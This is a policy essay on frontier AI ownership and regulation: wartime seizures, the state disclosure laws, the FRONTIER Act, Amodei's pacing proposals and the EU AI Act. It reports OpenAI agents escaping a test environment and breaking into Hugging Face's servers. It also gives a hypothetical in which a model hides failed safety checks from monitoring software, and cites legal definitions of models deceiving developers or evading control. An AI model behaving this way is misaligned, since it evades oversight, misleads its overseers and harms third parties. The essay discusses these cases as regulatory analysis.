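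Most of the US government's seizures of private businesses during the Second World War followed labor disputes that threatened production, or an employer's refusal to obey the National War Labor Board. Hanna lists dozens of seizures, including 3,300 coal mines, the aircraft maker North American Aviation and a factory belonging to AT&T's manufacturing arm. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a department store chain, out of his office after the company refused to obey the board. Many seizures were short. The government returned the railroads to their owners after 19 days in January 1944, and the Philadelphia transit system after two weeks that August.

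Takeovers usually followed an actual or threatened interruption in something the government thought it couldn't do without. The same was true of some peacetime takeovers. Truman took control of the railroads during labor disputes in 1946 and 1948, and in 2008 the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because the mortgage market was failing. The steel seizure of 1952 also began with a strike threat.

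Whether a government resorts to compulsion depends a lot on whether it has a substitute. In 1918 the army could not switch to another national telephone network. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over military uses of Claude in February 2026, the government threatened compulsion but ultimately ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, which it could do because other developers were available. It would not have that option if one company were far ahead of the rest.

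Based on the table, frontier AI in December 2026 looks most like encryption or AT&T, both of which stayed private. But its position could change quickly. A major war would put AI in the position of the railroads in 1917. A credible AGI might do the same if only one company had it and officials saw it as a comparable emergency.

The nuclear compromise of 1954 also depended on officials being able to tell a power station from a bomb well enough to license one and keep the other. Kot (2025) calls the ease of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones "dual-use distinguishability", and uses it to explain the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. It may also matter for ownership. A bank or an enemy can use the same model weights to find flaws in the bank's software, so officials can't keep the military version and release the rest as neatly as they did with reactors.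 That could push them toward controlling the whole technology. Encryption posed the same problem, however, and in that case the government relaxed its controls.

### Does every strategic technology end up under state authority?

Grogan, by contrast, argues that every dual-use technology that materially changed the power of states has come under government authority for national security purposes, though in different ways. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography. The government built nuclear technology and still has a monopoly on nuclear weapons. It runs classified networks separate from the public internet, licenses rocket launches and is a major customer for them, and requires telephone companies to give it access for security purposes. He expects AI to split in the same way, into a commercial track and a classified one that the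 public can't see.

This is mostly right as a description of military use. But Grogan says that governments end up controlling strategic applications, not owning the underlying science, which is compatible with private production. Private companies went on making and selling the technology in four of his five examples, and only nuclear weapons became a full state monopoly. Cryptography fits his claim poorly, because he concedes that it spread beyond the reach of regulators. His standard is also easy to meet. If a classified network or a procurement rule counts as state authority, almost any technology that armies use will qualify, and his claim can't be used to distinguish a regulated company from a nationalized one.

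Grogan's argument is more of a threat to the "arm's-length" half of the forecast. He argues that a government with a copy of an openly released model can use it on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. The forecast would fail if the classified track reached AGI first, but for that to happen the government would have to overtake companies that spend far more on training. None of his examples shows a government overtaking an industry that private companies already led.

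Leung's 2019 predictions, none of which requires state ownership, were more modest and have held up well. She expected AI companies to face more legislative constraints and more pressure to serve national defense, researchers to lose political influence, and the state to increase its power through tools such as export controls. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models used export controls.

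### How much weight the cases can bear

The eleven historical cases are too few to give a probability, and they are not all independent. One administration took over the railroads, the telephones and radio within about 16 months during a single war, and nuclear technology and AT&T each account for more than one case. With so few cases and four features to choose from, someone could find a rule that fits almost any conclusion, including the one about war.

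Hanna's much longer list shows that takeovers were common, which is not apparent from a short list of famous technologies. But he is sympathetic to public ownership and collected only takeovers, so his list cannot show how often a government in the same position left a company alone. He also counts changes of control without a change of owner, so the list includes a two-week seizure of a transit system as well as the TVA.

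All these cases are also American. Janson and Yoo note that in other major countries the government generally owned the telephone system, often through the post office. The technology was the same, so the difference must have come largely from politics and institutions. The American record is therefore a reasonable guide to what the US government would do, but a poor one to what the Chinese or French government would do. For the same reason, a change in American politics could matter more than anything in the table.

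## Transparency laws: what the states require of developers

As of December 2026, the main binding American rules written for frontier developers are state disclosure laws. Covered companies must publish a safety plan, describe each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based, which means practically every large developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

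### Which companies and risks California's law covers

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

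The revenue test exempts small companies, but it could miss an important one. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue could train the world's most capable model without having to write a safety plan. When it released the model, it would have to publish only a short notice covering such things as the model's languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents, but the statute's fines apply only to large developers.

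The compute test will cover more models over time. Only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions.

The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

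- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people can already find elsewhere. It also doesn't cover mass unemployment, election manipulation, or most military uses of a model.

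### Plans, reports and incidents

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must follow its plan and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

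The company must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A company that builds AGI will probably use it internally before selling it, and no model report is due until release. The summaries might therefore be the only notice of AGI that the law requires, and they are confidential. The statute expressly lets California pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the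 federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of incident count:

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
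- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a developer whose model weights are stolen, even by a foreign intelligence service, does not have to report the theft to California unless someone is hurt as a result. The law therefore gives officials who care most about espionage little beyond a published description of the developer's security practices.

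The law also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees whose job is to handle safety risks for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role has to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

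### A worked example

Suppose a company called Tamarack had $2 billion in sales in 2026, four times the revenue threshold. In January 2027 it starts training a model that will use 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the compute threshold. This makes it a large frontier developer, but it doesn't have to notify California that training has begun. It uses the model internally from May and releases it on 1 September.

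| What Tamarack owes under SB 53 | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | As soon as it qualifies as a large developer; material changes within 30 days | The public, on its website |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report on the new model | By 1 September | The public, on its website |
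| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours of discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
| Notice of whistleblower rights | On permanent display, or in writing every year | Employees responsible for safety risks |

On 10 October, engineers find that the model has been hiding failed safety checks from the company's monitoring software during ordinary work. If this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, Tamarack must report it by 25 October. Tamarack's own staff make that judgment first, and they have an obvious incentive to conclude that it hasn't.

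Now suppose Tamarack's plan is weak. It calls for two employees to spend an afternoon checking whether each model can help with biological weapons, and for managers to "consider" a delay if the result worries them. The plan covers all ten topics, and Tamarack follows it exactly. SB 53 gives the attorney general no clear ground for a penalty, because the law requires a company to describe its approach but doesn't set a minimum standard for that approach.

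A more careful company could end up worse off. If it promised six weeks of outside testing before every release and then cut this to three to keep up with a rival, it would have broken its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company of Tamarack's size, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, but the statute doesn't specify how to count them.

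So the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Publicity gives them a reason to promise more, since customers, journalists and legislators can compare Tamarack's afternoon of checks with what its rivals do. A plan like that would also look terrible to a jury after an accident. Embarrassment would probably deter a company this large more than the fine would.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk, and signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment replaced a compute-based test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, to $1 million for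 a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The New York law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm note. The rulemaking power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office could make the duties more specific without new legislation. The department's experience is with banks and insurers, which are used to much closer supervision than AI companies are.

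New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement as well, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The technology industry lobbied hard against that bill too, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

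The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send one to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

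The audit would catch a company that ignored its own plan. It wouldn't fix Tamarack's plan, because the auditor checks the company against the statute's duties and the company's own standards. The published assessment might still embarrass Tamarack if it described how little the two employees did.

From January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. The statement mainly gives names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and the law lists no safety grounds for refusing it, so the rule is only superficially like licensing. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Privately held companies must name every owner with 5% or more, so OpenAI would have to name Microsoft and SoftBank. A publicly traded company such as Alphabet need only name anyone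 who owns at least half.

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who do such audits. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer might still want an audit because a court hearing a claim that its AI caused harm could consider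 the audit, though the audit would not settle the case.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, and the agency can remove them from the register for misconduct.

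California is regulating auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. Illinois requires audits starting a year before California's auditor register has to exist. The first Illinois audits will depend heavily on which auditors the companies choose. If the two systems eventually work together, they could give officials an outside check on the companies without putting government staff inside them.

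| Law | Start | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | Dropped before the final version | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
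| SB 813, California | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 | None | Voluntary | None for developers |
| AB 1405, California | Register due by January 2029 | None | Only registered auditors may do covered audits | Removal from the register, and referral for enforcement |

### What these laws do for the forecast

Transparency laws support the forecast by giving officials some of what they might otherwise seek through ownership. Officials can read the companies' plans, learn of some incidents and hear from employees whom the company can't lawfully silence. Companies can also be fined for breaking safety promises that used to be voluntary. Shareholders keep their shares, and managers still choose the research. The leading companies seem willing to accept this, judging by Anthropic's and OpenAI's absence from the lobbying in Illinois.

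But none of the three states' laws lets an official stop a model. If Tamarack's report on 1 September described a serious danger, the emergency office could read it and the attorney general could check it for false statements, but the release could go ahead the same day. A frightened official would have to look for the power elsewhere, perhaps in emergency statutes not written for AI. Disclosure could even make intervention more likely, because it could alarm officials who have only drastic responses available.

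The information may also fail to reach the federal officials who have the power to intervene on national security grounds, because the summaries about an unreleased AGI would go to a state emergency office. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government, and this exception could apply more often the more a company works for the armed forces.

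The states have allowed for a federal system. California's emergency office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's rule. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, and there is a long political fight over whether it should.

### Enforcement so far relies on older law

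Of the three states' disclosure laws, only California's is in force in early December 2026, and no one seems to have been penalized under it. The biggest case so far relies on much older law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

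International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI, partly by making misleading statements about safety, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Neither that report nor CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions a claim under SB 53.

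OpenAI announced the attack publicly, but it is unclear whether SB 53 required the company to report it. News accounts mention no injuries, and the damage would have had to be enormous to count as a catastrophe. The only other possible basis is the rule on models that deceive their developer, and lawyers could dispute whether it applies.

The older laws also allow a wider range of remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Under SB 53, he could seek only a fine. The fines he seeks under the older laws are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models. That is closer to a power to stop an activity than anything in the new statutes.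 The order would bind only OpenAI, though it would enforce a rule that applies to every business in the state.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents are not confirmed attacks. Bonta says the full extent of the violations is still unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. He is a litigant, but it is a bad sign for a transparency law if the official who enforces it can say this more than ten months after it took effect. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled yet.

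States without a frontier AI law can use the same approach. In August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve all its records about the attack and warned that the company might have broken consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined them, and his state has no frontier AI law either.

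The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, is also investigating. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission has no frontier AI statute to enforce, so it will probably rely on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which dates from 1938. It used that power in a privacy case against Facebook, and the 2011 settlement required outside audits of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer would place the company under regular federal oversight without a new law or a change of owner.

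## Licensing and the power to block a model

A regulator can block a model by refusing a license or by issuing a stop order. Under licensing, a company needs permission before releasing a model, so the model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. Under a stop-order system, the company may go ahead until the regulator forbids it, so inaction lets the release happen. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because a backlog delays every company under licensing but none under stop orders.

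How strong either power is depends on five things:

- the trigger, which determines which companies or models the rule covers;
- the test that a model has to pass;
- the decision-maker;
- the deadline for a decision, and how long a refusal lasts;
- the appeal, including whether the model stays blocked while a court considers it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

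The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by computing power and money. It keeps California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier developer. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is an odd choice because the technology keeps getting cheaper, and a model trained with fewer operations might eventually be just as dangerous.

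Large developers would have duties much like those in the state laws, including a published safety plan and a yearly outside audit. The bill would also close two gaps in California's law. Theft of model weights would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, and the under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety plans. Tamarack, the invented company whose plan consisted of one afternoon of checks, could no longer satisfy the law just by following its own plan.

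Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the under secretary. The bill would not require developers themselves to get permission to train or release a model. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the under secretary and the company on whether the company's precautions are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally.

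Precautions pass the test if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and estimates a 2% chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. At 4% the expected loss is $400 billion, so it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 2% from 4%. The test also allows more risk from a more useful model, so an AGI with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a risk that would disqualify a less useful system.

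An unfavorable report from the verifier wouldn't block a model by itself. The company would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that is enough. The bill's fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, are mostly for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the paperwork. A company that met these requirements but rejected the verifier's advice might not be fined, unless later regulations made the advice binding.

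King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's license for poor work, which would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and each verifier would depend on a few very large customers.

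Capacity is a more basic problem. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the under secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If no organization has enough expertise and independence from the industry to qualify, the duty never begins. A June draft gave the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July text doesn't mention CAISI and provides no money for the under secretary's office beyond registration fees.

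### How a stop order would work

The commerce secretary has the power to block a model. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary can also act without a referral. An order could suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model, even if the developer is too small to need a verifier.

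Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Tamarack on 1 March 2028. The secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. Tamarack has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The secretary may appoint the hearing officer and has 30 days to decide. The provisional order expires no later than 15 April. If the secretary issues a final order on 12 April, it lasts until 11 July, and the secretary can renew it for another 90 days as many times as they like, provided they make a new finding for each renewal.

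Tamarack can't challenge the provisional order in court until the final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, so it would wait six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willful ones up to ten years in prison.

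This leaves room for abuse, because a secretary who wanted to punish a company for its politics could do it a lot of damage in 45 days. The president can fire the secretary at will, and the secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need their agreement. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, a model could qualify because the risk exists today, even if the disaster is years away.

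The bill has some safeguards against purely political orders. The secretary must send each order to Congress within three days and publish written reasons for a final order, though parts may be redacted. The secretary also can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These rules would probably keep a political order from lasting long, but a provisional order need not be public.

### What would happen to the state laws

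The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties. Laws that apply to every business would survive, so California could still bring a case like its current one against OpenAI.

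The June draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The head of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July clause is narrower but has no expiry date.

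On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a floor for state regulation instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would survive. She hadn't released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would presumably give way to the federal 72 hours, but other comparisons would be harder. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and a company could spend years in court over the answer.

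The revision also affects who could license AI. The July text bars states from requiring approval for training or release as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. Under a floor, a state might be able to require such approval, and a developer could then face several licensing authorities, each with its own test.

If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. To override a veto, they would need votes from about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. President Trump might well veto the bill, since the White House's March framework opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI, according to Lennett (2026),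 in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

### Amodei's proposals

In June, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and said that if a model failed the tests, its release should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

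Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before developing more advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access like an employee's, could notice a problem months before it would appear in a six-monthly report.

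The most original part is the speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

The wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If each model takes 300 days to develop, adding 60 days makes little difference. But if automation cut that to 30 days, a company could produce about twelve models a year. A 60-day wait would reduce this to four and a 90-day wait to three, while Anthropic's 14 days would still allow about eight. These figures assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working on it, so the slowdown would be smaller.

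The rule also needs to specify how much change makes a model new. If a company updated one model a little every day, each update might count as a new model, or none might. Developers would have an incentive to keep their changes just below whatever limit regulators set.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company can share that goal without accepting that officials should have a veto. Common Dreams describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

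Some critics think it is still too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. If Congress passed it and the ban worked, American companies could not lawfully build the strongest kinds of AGI, and the question of who would own them would mostly disappear.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Outside China, the largest regime with the legal power to block general-purpose models is the EU's AI Act. Its duties on these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the EU threshold.

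Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, but they must test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can then require the company to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. Before doing so, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and can make any of the company's promises from those talks binding.

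Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Tamarack, with $2 billion in sales, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but a challenge doesn't automatically suspend them.

The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, so it could keep Tamarack's model from customers in Paris but could not directly stop its training in California. A company close to AGI might decide to forgo European sales for a while, especially if the model is worth more to it in internal use than on sale. In early December 2026, the Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old, and it was not yet clear whether it would withdraw a model that many European businesses already relied on.

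| | FRONTIER Act, stop order | Amodei's proposals | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations | Frontier models, including before internal use | Usually 10^25 operations |
| Test | Imminent catastrophic risk | High safety standards for four dangers | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk |
| Decision-maker | Commerce secretary | The government | European Commission |
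| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next, extendable | Depends on the decision |
| Appeal | Hearing, then a federal court in Washington | For Congress to settle | EU courts |

### Regulating models or companies

All three regimes use models as a trigger, at least in part. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulators should focus on companies instead, and decide which ones to cover by a measure such as total spending on AI research. The number of computing operations needed for a given level of capability keeps changing. Many dangers also come from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its weights or supervises the AI systems that do its research, and a test of one finished model would miss much of this.

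The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it could miss a small company with a dangerous model, perhaps one built cheaply by copying a larger company's work. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act uses spending to decide which companies need a verifier, but its stop orders apply to particular models, even those from companies that spend very little. The verifier examines a company's management as well as its models.

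Company-based regulation fits the forecast less comfortably than it may seem to, because the regulator has to judge whether managers are doing their jobs properly rather than whether a product is safe enough. That brings the regulator closer to running the company. Bank supervisors already judge managers in this way, and American banks are still privately owned. But those supervisors know from experience what a sound bank looks like, and nobody yet has that kind of experience with a company building AGI.

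### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it, or shapes the rules to keep out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. A draft of President Trump's order against state AI laws called those laws "fear-based regulatory capture", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. In 2026 Scientific American noted that one of Anthropic's calls for restraint came days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that skeptics saw such warnings as business strategy.

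Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that rules aimed at the largest developers would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out, because only they can afford large legal teams, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy without addressing the officials who could switch it off.

The first part of this argument is only partly convincing. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be compulsory only for companies that had spent at least $10 billion, so a startup would not have to pay for one. The burden would probably fall on companies growing toward that threshold. If the speed limit covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, it might even hurt the leader most, because companies that were behind could use the wait to catch up. Whether the limit would help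 Anthropic depends on whether it is ahead, and Google says a model it released in November ranks first on a leading index of coding agents.

Capture is more likely in the technical details, because companies know more about their models than any official does. According to thezvi, a newsletter on AI, a determined company could probably game any risk report, however it was specified. The newsletter says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that the company treats as the real one. Embedded evaluators might help, although the newsletter also says companies promised them full access and have not provided it. So a company could influence what the regulator knows without helping to write the statute.

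Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Even an honest regulator may block too little if it relies on the companies for information, and a dishonest one may block the wrong company. Appeals help a company that was wrongly blocked, but nobody is likely to appeal when the regulator does nothing.

### Whether a regulator that can halt training is at arm's length

Regulators in other industries have had the power to stop a product while the companies they regulate stayed under private control. The Federal Aviation Administration kept Boeing's 737 MAX out of passenger service for 20 months from March 2019. The order applied to one model from one company, and it cost Boeing billions of dollars. Shareholders still owned Boeing, and its board still chose its managers.

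Halting a training run goes further, because it interferes with research as well as sales. Even so, if an official can only say no, the company still chooses what to try next. But a refusal often comes with conditions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a stop order could allow training to continue only with particular safeguards, and it would have to set out what would end the restriction. One such order, issued under a public standard and subject to court review, would be consistent with the forecast. If the secretary kept renewing the order and the company had to negotiate each new experiment with the Commerce Department, the state would be directing research.

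Amodei's speed limit has a similar weak point. A fixed 60-day wait is a general rule that every company can plan around. If an agency could extend the wait for individual developers, it would have a say in when each one starts its next model, which may be the most valuable research decision an AI company makes.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government by making the act's emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could no longer rely on a broad reading of an old emergency statute for that purpose, and a company could sue if he tried. But the clause covers only that ground, so a president who said that a foreign rival might get hold of a model could still use export controls, as the administration did with Anthropic's models in June.

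## Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

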